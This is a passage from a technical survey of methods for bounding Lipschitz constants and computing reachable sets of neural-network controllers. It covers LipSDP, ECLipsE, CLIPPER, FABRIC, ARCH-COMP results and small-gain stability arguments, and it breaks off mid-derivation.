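Semidefinite methods get tighter bounds than the product of the layers' norms by accounting for how a ReLU responds when its input changes. The output either stays the same or moves in the same direction as the input, and it never moves further than the input does.

Take two inputs to a network with one hidden layer, and let d be the difference between them. Let v_i be the resulting change in the input of neuron i, and z_i the change in its output. For ReLU, z_i always lies between 0 and v_i, so

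z_i (v_i − z_i) ≥ 0

This is the slope restriction. Multiplying it by 2t_i, where t_i is any number that is not negative, and adding up over the neurons gives a sum S that is also never negative:

S = Σ 2t_i z_i (v_i − z_i) ≥ 0

The numbers t_i, called multipliers, are the diagonal entries of a matrix T. Now suppose that some choice of multipliers satisfies the following condition for all values of d and z_i, including values that the network can't produce:

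S + (change in output)² − L²·(size of d)² ≤ 0

For two real inputs, S is at least 0, so the squared change in output is at most L² times the squared size of d, and L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The changes v_i and the change in output are linear in d and the z_i, so the left-hand side is a quadratic form, a sum of squares and products of these variables. Such a form is never positive exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the smallest L for which suitable multipliers exist is a semidefinite program. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as LipSDP.

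In the valve function, both neurons receive x, so v_1 = v_2 = d, and the change in output is z_1 − z_2. With both multipliers equal to 1 (T = I) and L = 1, the left-hand side is minus a perfect square:

2z_1(d − z_1) + 2z_2(d − z_2) + (z_1 − z_2)² − d² = −(d − z_1 − z_2)²

This is never positive, so LipSDP gives a bound of 1, which is the true constant.

Any multipliers that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, even if others would give a tighter one. A user can therefore verify a solver's answer by checking its multipliers against the condition. Xu and Sivaranjani's method includes this check because rounding sometimes makes a solver return multipliers that fail it.

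The biases do not appear in this calculation because they cancel when one input is subtracted from the other. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has the same weights as the valve function but is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. LipSDP gives 1 for both because its bound has to hold for every choice of biases. Kuang and colleagues showed that this can make the bound for a single layer too high by a factor that grows with the layer's width, and that these factors can multiply in deep networks.

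LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer needs less computation but uses only one per layer, which makes it sensitive to rescaling. For the rescaled valve function, LipSDP-Neuron still gives the exact value of 1, with multipliers of 100 and 1, while LipSDP-Layer can't give a bound below 5.

### The correction to LipSDP

The original paper had a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which it described as the most accurate. This variant also used multipliers for pairs of neurons, so T could have entries off the diagonal. For a pair with multiplier t, it added the term

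2t(z_1 − z_2)((v_1 − v_2) − (z_1 − z_2))

and assumed that this is never negative either. But the slope restriction applies to the change in one neuron, and the difference between the changes in two neurons need not obey it.

The valve function is a counterexample. As x goes from −1 to 0, both neurons' inputs rise by 1. The first neuron's output rises by 1 and the second's stays at 0, so the extra term equals −2t. With t = 1/2 and the other multipliers at zero, the extra term for this network is −(z_1 − z_2)², which cancels the squared change in output. The condition then holds with L = 0, so the variant would certify that the valve never moves, although it goes from shut to fully open.

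ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, credit Pauli and colleagues with reporting counterexamples, and avoid them by keeping T diagonal. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already do so and remain valid. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the bounds from the full version almost matched a simple lower bound. Since that version can give values below the true constant, its close match is not evidence that LipSDP is tight.

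### One small problem per layer

For a deeper network, LipSDP puts the slope restrictions of all the neurons into one large matrix. On Xu and Sivaranjani's random networks of width 60, LipSDP-Neuron took 28 seconds for 10 layers and 417 seconds for 25. Taking about 15 times as long for 2.5 times the layers is closer to cubic growth than to the exponential growth they describe. At either rate, LipSDP-Neuron is too slow for large networks.

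Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most of the matrix is zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this sparsity to replace the single large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which saves time without losing accuracy. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) goes further and handles one layer at a time.

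After each layer, ECLipsE keeps an inequality that limits the changes in that layer's outputs in terms of the change in the network's input. For the valve function, with both multipliers equal to 1, the inequality is

(z_1 − z_2)² ≤ d²

The computation for the next layer depends on the earlier layers only through the matrix that describes the left-hand side. Each step is therefore a small semidefinite program involving the weights of just two neighbouring layers, and the total time grows in proportion to depth.

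Splitting the matrix condition this way is exact, but the bound can still be looser than LipSDP's because ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers by looking one layer ahead and never revises them, while LipSDP chooses all the multipliers together. With a single hidden layer, the two methods give the same bound. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, so it needs no solver. For the valve function, the formula gives a bound of √2, or about 1.41.

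### Using the input region

All of these bounds are global. ECLipsE-Gen-Local extends ECLipsE to a ball around a chosen input, where it can often narrow the slope range of individual neurons. The slope of a ReLU can be anything from 0 to 1 over all inputs, but it is 1 if the neuron stays active throughout the ball and 0 if it stays inactive.

At each layer, the matrix from the previous step gives a Lipschitz bound for each neuron's input. Multiplying it by the ball's radius bounds how far that input can move from its value at the centre. The algorithm uses this range to narrow the bounds on the neuron's slope, chooses the multipliers, and moves on to the next layer.

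For example, on the region from 0.1 to 0.9, the valve function's two neurons have inputs of 1.5 and 0.5 at the centre, 0.5. Neither input changes by more than 0.4 within the region, so both neurons stay active and the hidden layer is affine there. The algorithm can then multiply the two weight matrices, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, the exact local constant. The biases matter because they help determine these inputs at the centre.

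In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use a more precise description of ReLU and add a test that can confirm a computed local bound is exact. Because their semidefinite programs are too large to solve for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

Shi and colleagues showed in 2022 that bound propagation can also produce local Lipschitz bounds. The slope of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, with a switch for each neuron that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Bounds on the neurons' inputs fix some of the switches, and the method then bounds the product over all settings of the others. The valve function's slope is s_1 − s_2, where s_1 and s_2 are its two switches. On [−2, 1] neither switch is fixed, so the slope lies between −1 and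 1 and the local constant is at most 1.

Branch and bound can tighten the estimate further. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), splitting the region at x = 0 leaves both neurons active on one side and both inactive on the other. The slope is 0 in each half, a result LipSDP can't reach. On a large region, however, few neurons are fixed as active or inactive, and Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation then provides little information.

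### Results on random networks

Xu and Sivaranjani compared 13 algorithms on random networks with five inputs and two outputs. For three of these networks, the gaps between the bounds grow quickly with depth. The local bounds cover a ball of radius 1.

| Method | 5 layers, width 40 | 25 layers, width 60 | 70 layers, width 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 24.3 | 106,596 | 8 × 10^14 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 8.7 (0.01 s) | 270 (0.05 s) | 3 × 10^7 (0.6 s) |
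| ECLipsE | 4.9 (5 s) | 34 (44 s) | 67,676 (770 s) |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 3.8 (7 s) | 7.9 (417 s) | 32,328 (1,604 s) |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate variant | 4.6 (7 s) | 0.002 (36 s) | 4,764 (1,431 s) |

Across the four widths tested, the product bound was 4 to 6 times as high as LipSDP-Neuron's at 5 layers and about 8,000 to 22,000 times as high at 25. ECLipsE's bound was within 40% of LipSDP-Neuron's at 5 layers, but 4 to 9 times as high at 25. The original ECLipsE paper described its estimates as comparable to the best existing ones, but in these tests that was true only for the shallow networks.

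For the networks with 30 to 70 layers, Xu and Sivaranjani had to split LipSDP's task into pieces of ten layers and multiply the results, which brings back some of the product bound's looseness. On a network of 70 layers and width 60, the split version of LipSDP gave a bound of 1,760, while GLipSDP, a variant by Pauli and colleagues that could treat the network as a whole, gave 201. This difference shows how much looseness splitting adds, since GLipSDP matched LipSDP-Neuron on all 20 of the smaller networks. At greater widths GLipSDP mostly ran out of time.

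On 11 of the 20 smaller networks, LipSDP-Neuron's global bound was lower than the local bound from the most accurate variant of ECLipsE-Gen-Local, even though a local bound only has to hold on a smaller region. Choosing multipliers one layer at a time can loosen the bound more than the local information tightens it. A global bound also holds on every smaller region, so a user who can run both calculations can take the lower result.

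Local information sometimes makes the bound much tighter. On a network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the local bound was 0.00005 and the split LipSDP bound was 443, 8.6 million times as high. A local bound this low means that the output hardly changes anywhere in the region. Deep random networks can be this flat, but a controller this flat would be useless, so ratios this large are unlikely for real controllers.

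Tight local bounds also need a small enough region. For the random network with 30 layers of width 128, the local bound fell from about 85,000 at a radius of 1/5 to 0.009 at 1/25. At 1/3,125 it equalled the slope at the centre to the four digits reported. Since that slope is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, the estimate at that radius is essentially exact.

### Results on trained networks

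There is much less evidence from trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, one in the usual way and the other with a penalty on steep slopes. They then used a faster variant of their method to compute local bounds around 20 images.

At a radius of 1/2, where each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, the bound was 78.7 around every image for the ordinary network and 60.0 for the penalised one, because the region was too large for local information to distinguish the images. At a radius of 1/256, the bounds ranged from 14.6 to 21.1 for the ordinary network and from 5.5 to 9.7 for the penalised one.

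The product bound for the penalised network was 236, about four times the local bound at radius 1/2. This ratio is far smaller than those for deep random networks. The controllers in the collision-avoidance and cruise-control tests have five or six hidden layers, so the results for shallow networks are probably the better guide to them.

Even the improved bounds certify very little. For the 20 images, the penalised network provably keeps its answer within an average distance of 0.012, compared with 0.002 using the product bound. A distance of 0.012 corresponds to changing one pixel by about three of its 255 grey levels, or all 784 pixels by about a ninth of a level each. Xu and Sivaranjani also searched for harmful changes up to a distance of 1/2, about 40 times as far, and changed the network's answer on only 4.25% of test images. A failed search doesn't prove that an image is safe, but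 the gap suggests that the certificates cover only a small part of the safe distance.

Syed and Hu (2025) conclude in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that semidefinite methods still scale much worse than the product bound, despite the work on splitting them into smaller problems.

### Sampling estimates

Sampling avoids large optimisation problems, but its estimates approach the Lipschitz constant from below. Nazarov and colleagues compared two sampling methods with LipMIP and LipSDP on their small trained networks. One method picks inputs at random, and the other divides the input space into parts and takes more samples from those where the slopes found so far are steep or highly variable.

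| Hidden layers | Best sampled value | Exact (LipMIP) | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.08 | 77.09 | 100.8 |
| 8, 8 | 79.02 | 79.25 | 104.7 |
| 20, 20 | 290.1 | 349.7 | 479.5 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 89.9 | out of time | 126.0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 94.1 | out of time | 429.1 |

On the two smallest networks, sampling came within 0.3% of the exact value in under three seconds. On the network with two layers of 20 units, the better sampling method was still 17% too low after 150,000 samples and 45 seconds, while LipMIP computed the exact value in six seconds. A user could not have detected this error from the sampling results alone.

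LipSDP's bounds were 31% to 37% above the exact values. Some of this gap may come from the choice of norm, since LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant and LipMIP was built for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. For the deepest network, Nazarov and colleagues describe the LipSDP bound of 429 as very loose because it is 356% above the sampled value of 94. But the sampled value may be much too low. If both figures use the same norm, the true constant could be anywhere between them.

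CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled slopes, has a similar problem. Goodfellow pointed out in 2018 that CLEVER can miss a network's steep parts and so overestimate the safe distance. Sampling is still useful for checking upper bounds, because a sampled slope above a supposed upper bound proves the bound wrong.

### What a single constant leaves out

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can greatly overstate a controller's sensitivity to some inputs. Suppose a command equals 0.001 times a distance in feet plus 2 times an angle in radians. Its Lipschitz constant is about 2, almost all of it due to the angle. If the distance is wrong by 100 feet and the angle is right, the command changes by 0.1, but the Lipschitz bound allows a change of 200.

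Measuring the distance in thousands of feet raises the constant to about 2.24, but the bound for the same error falls from 200 to 0.22 because the error is now 0.1 instead of 100. A lower Lipschitz constant therefore indicates a better guarantee only if the units are the same. Using a separate constant for each input avoids the problem, and ECLipsE-Gen-Local can compute these constants for any chosen set of inputs and outputs. In this example they are 0.001 per foot and 2 per radian.

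The choice of norm matters even when all inputs have the same unit. Engineers often know a separate error limit for each sensor, which makes the set of possible inputs a box. The smallest Euclidean ball around a box with n equal sides has a radius of √n times half a side. √n is about 2.2 for five inputs and 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If the output depends on only one input, the Euclidean bound is too high by a factor of √n.

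A global Lipschitz constant also depends only on where the controller is steepest, so a controller that has to react sharply in one situation will have a large constant even if it responds gently in all others.

The Lipschitz constant doesn't describe the direction of the response either, which matters in a closed loop. Suppose the next state is x + u, where x is the current state and u is the controller's action. The controller u = −x brings the state to zero in one step, while u = x doubles it at every step. Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a stability condition that uses only this number has to allow for both.

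## Simulated vehicles: reachable sets over many control steps

An output range, like a Lipschitz constant, leaves out the direction of the controller's response if the calculation treats the command as separate from the state that produced it.

Suppose a vehicle's position x changes by the command u at every step, and the controller is u = −0.5x. The next position is x + u = 0.5x, so any set of positions halves in width at each step. Interval arithmetic bounds the position and the command separately. If x is in [−1, 1], then u is in [−0.5, 0.5], and the computed range for x + u is [−1.5, 1.5]. The computed set therefore grows by half at each step. After 20 steps it is about 3,300 times as wide as the initial set, while the true set is about a millionth as wide.

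### How repetition loosens bounds

This growth occurs because the calculation ignores the correlation between x and u. The next position could be 1.5 only if x were 1 and u were 0.5 at the same time, but the controller gives 0.5 only when x is −1. The same dependency problem made the interval bounds on the valve function too wide, but here the dependency is between the network and the plant. A better verifier for the network alone would not help, because [−0.5, 0.5] is already the exact range of the command.

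The shape of the computed set can cause further growth, known as the wrapping effect. Suppose the state has two coordinates and the closed loop rotates it by 45 degrees at each step. A square of states stays the same size as it turns, but a tool that stores one interval per coordinate has to enclose the tilted square in an upright box with sides √2 times as long. The next step rotates this larger box, which then needs a still larger box around it, and after 20 steps the sides are 1,024 times as long as at the start.

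Taking smaller steps makes the wrapping worse. Over a quarter turn, two steps of 45 degrees double the size of the box, while ten steps of 9 degrees make it 3.8 times as large. Rotation is common in vehicle models. It occurs when a car's heading changes and when a spring oscillates, since the oscillation rotates the state in the plane of position and speed.

### Sets that keep correlations

Zonotopes avoid both problems if the system is linear. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors, called generators, to a centre, with each generator multiplied by a factor that can take any value from −1 to 1. For the vehicle, x = α and u = −0.5α, so the next position is 0.5α. This result is exact because the two terms share the factor α and partly cancel. Rotating a zonotope rotates each generator, so a tilted square doesn't need a box around it.

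A neural network is not linear, so its zonotope needs an error term. Suppose the network's command always stays within 0.1 of −0.5x. The next position is then 0.5α + 0.1β, where β is a new factor for the error. One step later it is 0.25α + 0.05β + 0.1γ. Each step halves the existing terms and adds a new error term, so the half-width of the set falls from 1 towards 0.2. With separate intervals for position and command, the half-width would grow without limit.

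*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) applies this idea to the whole loop by writing the network and the plant as linear expressions in shared symbols, which preserves the linear dependencies between them. But every step adds generators. Tools keep the number manageable by merging the smaller ones into a box, which brings back some wrapping.

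Zonotopes are also convex, while the set of outputs a network produces often is not. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) describes convex enclosures as often too loose for verification, and uses polynomial zonotopes, in which factors can also multiply each other. For example, a polynomial zonotope can represent the curve of points (α, α²) exactly, but an ordinary zonotope has to include a region around it.

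Taylor models instead describe the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval for the error. For example, sin x is close to x − x³/6, with an error of at most |x|⁵/120. This bound is at most 0.00026 for x between −0.5 and 0.5, but it rises about a thousandfold, to 0.27, when the range is four times as wide, from −2 to 2. Once a computed set becomes too wide, the error can therefore widen the set at the next step, which increases the error again.

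Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, reduce this problem by fitting each polynomial to the whole set instead of using a Taylor expansion around the set's centre. They tested the method on TORA, a cart on a spring that a rotating weight steadies. For the published initial set, the two methods' results agreed to eight digits. The Taylor method completed the calculation for initial sets up to 76 times the published width, and the new method for sets up to 102 times that width.

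However, better polynomials do not remove wrapping. In another of Xie and Alanwar's tests, the true states contracted to a single point, but with both kinds of polynomial the computed sets grew out of control once the box carried from step to step was about 1 wide.

### The yearly comparison

ARCH-COMP is the main test of these methods, an annual comparison that includes the cruise-control and VerticalCAS tasks. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 tasks, using the same server throughout.

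In most tasks, the controller measures the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. The tool bounds the command over the current reachable set, then encloses every state the plant can pass through until the next measurement. The proof therefore also covers the moments between control steps.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN and follows the plant with Taylor models. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but zonotopes for the network. The fourth tool, immrax, combines CROWN's linear bounds with intervals or polytopes (sets with flat faces).

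The table gives the time in seconds for each proof. A dash means that the tool produced no proof of the full task.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | – | 67 | 825 | – |
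| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – |
| CartPole | – | – | – | – |

No tool is best on every benchmark. CORA is much faster than the others on the quadrotor, but it could neither prove nor disprove the double pendulum specification, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved.

False properties are often easier to settle than true ones because a single violating run disproves them. The airplane model has 12 state variables, yet three tools refuted its specification in two to seven seconds each. An ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors, so CORA recomputes a violating run with reachable sets before it reports a violation.

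The networks in these tasks are far smaller than the largest ones in VNN-COMP. Sasaki and colleagues report that the networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 outputs, except in VerticalCAS, where the outputs are nine advisory scores.

The four tools' verdicts hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but JuliaReach became faster and now proves the double pendulum property in 14 minutes instead of 40. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) also reported results comparable to the previous year's, with slight gains in speed.

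### The quadrotor and the cost of splitting

The quadrotor is a drone with 12 state variables, for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and sets the control inputs every 0.1 seconds. The drone starts with each of its three position coordinates and three velocity components anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Within five seconds, or 50 control steps, it has to bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there.

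CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds because it divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces, splitting the range of each position into eight parts and the range of only one velocity into two. CROWN-Reach can use a graphics processor to speed up its network bounds, but the organisers list none in the server, so it might run faster on other hardware.

Splitting works because each piece starts small, which keeps the approximation errors small. But halving each of n uncertain dimensions gives 2ⁿ pieces, which is 64 for the six uncertain quantities here and would be 4,096 if all 12 were uncertain.

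JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only when each of the six quantities started between −0.004 and 0.004. If the positions are in metres, the proof covers only a drone that starts within four millimetres of the centre along each axis. This range is 100 times narrower than the original in each dimension, so the set has a trillionth of the volume. The proof took about 10 seconds, so covering the whole original set with pieces of this size would take a trillion runs, or about 300,000 years one after another.

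Tools can save time by splitting only where it helps. Xie and Alanwar split only along the widest dimension and needed two to four pieces for a simple oscillator with two state variables. They point out that this advantage disappears when errors grow in several directions at once.

### Navigation with two differently trained networks

In the navigation task, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must reach a square around the origin after six seconds without entering an obstacle between them. The controller acts every 0.2 seconds, or 30 times in total. The organisers provide two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the plant, initial set and specification are the same for both.

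One network comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from individual states. The training program for the other network represented uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusted the weights using the whole set of outputs. This is a form of certified training, which researchers have studied mainly on image classifiers.

CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the ordinary network, but only 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 640 pieces and took 135 seconds for the ordinary network, compared with 25 pieces and 22 seconds for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax proved the property only for the robust network.

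The rest of the task is the same, so the difference must come from the networks' weights. Both networks satisfy the specification, so the robust one is easier to prove safe but no safer by this measure. The comparison covers one pair of networks, so it can't show how large the gain usually is.

A controller labelled robust can also fail its specification. Three tools showed that the more robust of the two double-pendulum controllers violates its specification, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the less robust one satisfies its own. But the more robust controller had a stricter specification, which required every state variable to stay between −1.5 and 1.5, while the other allowed a range from −1.7 to 2.

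### CartPole and docking

In CartPole, a controller moves a cart to balance a pole. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a proof must cover 500 control steps, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed sets too loose for most tools.

The specification is also strict. The cart can start up to 0.1 from the middle of its rail but must stay within 0.001 of it during the last two seconds. The computed set has to become 100 times narrower in this direction, so even a small overestimate at the end can make the proof fail. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of its volume. That proof took 227 seconds.

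The docking task has only four state variables and 40 control steps. A spacecraft approaches another one and has to keep its speed below a limit that falls with the distance between them:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 away along each of two axes, with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 along each. No tool proved the property. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the comparison.

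The specification also leaves little room for error. At the nearest corner of the initial set, the distance is about 99 and the speed limit is about 0.403. The spacecraft can start there at a speed of 0.396, less than 2% below the limit. JuliaReach could prove the property after halving the range of initial velocities, which lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198.

But the specification can't have caused CORA's reachable set to grow uncontrollably, because that set depends only on the plant and the network. The plant's equations are linear, and zonotopes can enclose linear motion closely. The growth therefore probably comes from the network, which has 512 neurons and receives a wide range of positions.

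### Timing and the mathematical model

immrax assumes that the controller acts continuously, which gives a different closed loop from control at fixed intervals and changes the verdict for the single pendulum. The pendulum's angle has to be between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it is when the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. When immrax's developers simulated continuous control, the angle was still outside that range at half a second.

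Sasaki and colleagues report a similar disagreement about attitude control, in which a controller steers the orientation of a rigid body. Their account is inconsistent, because they list a violation for immrax in the results table but write in the text that the tool verified the property.

A larger change is to replace the differential equations with a discrete-time model. The organisers allow Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step:

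next state = present state + step length × rate of change

This simplifies the calculation, but the result applies only to the simplified model. A frictionless spring, for example, oscillates with constant amplitude. With Euler steps of half a second, the amplitude grows by 12% per step and roughly triples in five seconds.

### CLIPPER: branching over the network and the plant

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents CLIPPER, a discrete-time tool that writes out all the control steps as one long computation, with a copy of the network and the plant for each step. Linear bound propagation can then work backwards through the whole computation to the initial state. For the simple vehicle, x and −0.5x combine into 0.5x before the method computes any interval.

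Standard network verifiers have linear bounds for activations such as ReLU, but not for a whole plant equation that combines several variables, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER uses a grid to build linear bounds for such equations.

Straight lines between the values of x² at the grid points −1, 0 and 1 give |x|, which lies above x² by at most 1/4 on [−1, 1]. So x² lies between |x| − 1/4 and |x|. Bound propagation needs one line below and one above, and the tightest pair for this grid is the constant lines −1/4 and 1, with a gap of 1.25. After a split at 0, the lines x − 1/4 and x bound x² on the right half, with a gap of only 0.25.

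CLIPPER can split the initial state, the state at any later step, or the input to a neuron. It chooses the split that it estimates will improve the bound most. Akinwande and colleagues tested later splits on two tasks, with 96 pieces in each case. Allowing CLIPPER to split later states as well as the initial state made the volume of the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

They then ran CLIPPER and several other tools on discrete-time versions of 12 ARCH-COMP instances. Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of them and CORA 8, but these totals include false specifications, for which a tool only had to compute reachable sets. Of the eight specifications they count as true, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five:

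| Discrete-time task | CLIPPER (seconds) | CORA (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60 |
| TORA, staying in the safe region | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 79 | 13 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 865 | 265 |
| Navigation, robust training | 106 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – |

CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle, a simple model of a car, and on both navigation tasks. In all three, the heading changes, which rotates the reachable set. CLIPPER stores a box at each step, and Akinwande and colleagues think it is probably slower because of wrapping, the overestimate that comes from enclosing a rotated set in a box.

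These times are not comparable with the ARCH-COMP results. CORA proved the quadrotor and attitude control properties only in continuous time. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code, and their results are little evidence of how well the unmodified tool works.

Discretizing time can change whether a specification is true. Three of the four false specifications, two for TORA and one for the single pendulum, are true in continuous time, where CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved them. The two TORA tasks use Euler steps of half a second, which are long enough to distort the spring's motion considerably.

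The remaining TORA task, in which the cart has to stay within 2 of the centre, also has a problem. The paper lists a step of one second. With an Euler step that long, a cart that starts in the middle of the initial set moves from 0.65 to 0, then −1.33, then −2.65. The network can't prevent this, because its first command takes four steps to affect the cart's position. The specification is therefore false as written, yet CLIPPER and four other tools reported proofs and random sampling found no violation. The runs probably used a shorter step than the paper lists.

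CLIPPER never split a neuron in any of these tasks. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the error came from the plant, so splitting a state was always expected to give a greater improvement. In the first pass on the unicycle, only seven of the network's 500 neurons had an undecided sign.

CLIPPER's developers also tried a larger network, which brakes a car using simulated camera images. An earlier analysis had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. The developers settled 1,105 of these with a physical argument that the car would stop in time even if the network never braked. Bounding the network settled only 11 more.

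### FABRIC: working from both ends

A verifier can shorten the forward calculation by also working backwards from the goal or from the unsafe states. Suppose the simple vehicle's position must be within 0.1 of zero after four steps. Each step halves the position, so any state within 0.8 of zero after the first step will meet the goal three steps later. If the vehicle starts between −1 and 1, the true set after one step is [−0.5, 0.5], but even an enclosure of [−0.75, 0.75] is tight enough to complete the proof.

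*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward reachability for nonlinear plants. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC needs a set of earlier states that are all certain to reach it, whatever the disturbances. This set may leave out some of those states, but it has to contain the whole forward set. To prove that the system avoids danger, FABRIC needs a set that includes every earlier state that could lead to danger. This set may also include some safe states, but it must not overlap the forward set.

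Working backwards is difficult because many states can produce the same command. To find every state that could lead to danger, FABRIC starts with the system's whole operating region. It computes a smaller box that still contains all the dangerous states, uses that box to get tighter bounds on the network and the plant, and repeats. For attitude control, this refinement reduced the final box's volume by a factor of about 200. To find states that are certain to reach a goal, FABRIC picks a candidate box and checks it with a forward calculation.

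FABRIC worked best on the unicycle. With the largest network, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds to check both that the car reaches its goal and that it avoids the unsafe states. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove the first and 409 to prove the second, so it was about 3.7 times faster overall. On TORA, forward analysis took two to three seconds, and FABRIC was slower. For attitude control, FABRIC was faster at proving avoidance, but took about twice as long as forward analysis to check both properties.

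Akinwande and colleagues also trained networks with half, the same number and twice as many neurons as the ARCH-COMP controllers. The times for forward analysis, in seconds, show how much the size of the network matters:

| Task | Half the neurons | Same number | Twice the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Unicycle | 1,303 | 1,158 | 2,928 |
| Attitude control | 6,980 | 5,823 | 7,223 |

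Going from half to twice the original number of neurons raised the time by at most a factor of 2.3, and by only 3% for attitude control. The task made a far larger difference, with attitude control taking more than 2,000 times as long as TORA despite having half as many control steps. The network's weights can also matter more than its size, since retraining the navigation controller with the same number of neurons made CORA's proof about 180 times faster.

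## Stabilising controllers: guarantees without a time limit

A reachable-set proof covers a fixed period, such as five seconds for the quadrotor. Some controllers need a guarantee without a time limit because they must hold a system at an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it, such as a drone hovering or a pendulum balanced upright. A reachable-set calculation can't rule out failure after its last step unless the computed set ends up inside the set it started from.

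Lipschitz bounds and output ranges can each support a proof of stability for all future time. A Lipschitz bound on the controller is enough if the plant responds weakly to commands. Output ranges can show that some measure of the distance from equilibrium falls at every step.

### The small-gain condition

Take the plant

x' = 0.5x + u

where x' is the next state and u is the command. A constant command of 1 drives the state towards 2, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The plant's gain is the largest ratio of the size of its states to the size of the commands when it starts from zero, where the size of a sequence is the square root of its sum of squares. For this plant the gain is 2.

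The small-gain condition requires the plant's gain times the controller's Lipschitz constant to be below 1. Any controller with u(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant below 0.5 therefore stabilises this plant.

To see why, suppose the constant is 0.4. The commands are then at most 0.4 times as large as the states. The states are at most twice as large as the commands, plus some amount c that depends on where the system started. Together these give

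size of states ≤ 0.8 × size of states + c

so the size of the states is at most 5c. An endless sequence can have a finite sum of squares only if its terms shrink to zero, so the state settles at the equilibrium. The argument does not involve the number of steps, so nothing accumulates over time.

The controller u = −0.9x also stabilises the plant, giving x' = −0.4x, but the small-gain condition doesn't certify it because its Lipschitz constant is 0.9. The constant doesn't capture the direction of the response, and u = 0.9x, which has the same constant, makes the state grow without limit. Among controllers of the form u = kx, every k between −1.5 and 0.5 stabilises the plant, but the small-gain condition certifies only the half of that range between −0.5 and 0.5.

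The condition can't be applied to an unstable plant such as x' = 1.2x + u, because the state grows even without commands and so the plant has no finite gain. Lowering the controller's Lipschitz constant doesn't help, because a controller that always outputs zero has the lowest possible constant and still leaves the plant unstable.

### Adding the direction of the response

One remedy is to split the controller into a known linear part and a remainder r(x), which can be a neural network. With u = −x + r(x), the unstable plant becomes x' = 0.2x + r(x), which has a gain of 1.25. The small-gain condition now certifies any remainder with r(0) = 0 and a Lipschitz constant below 0.8.

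Quadratic constraints are a more general remedy. Suppose that the controller for the original plant, x' = 0.5x + u, has u(0) = 0 and slopes between −1 and 0. The command then never has the same sign as the state and is never larger than it, so

−u(u + x) ≥ 0

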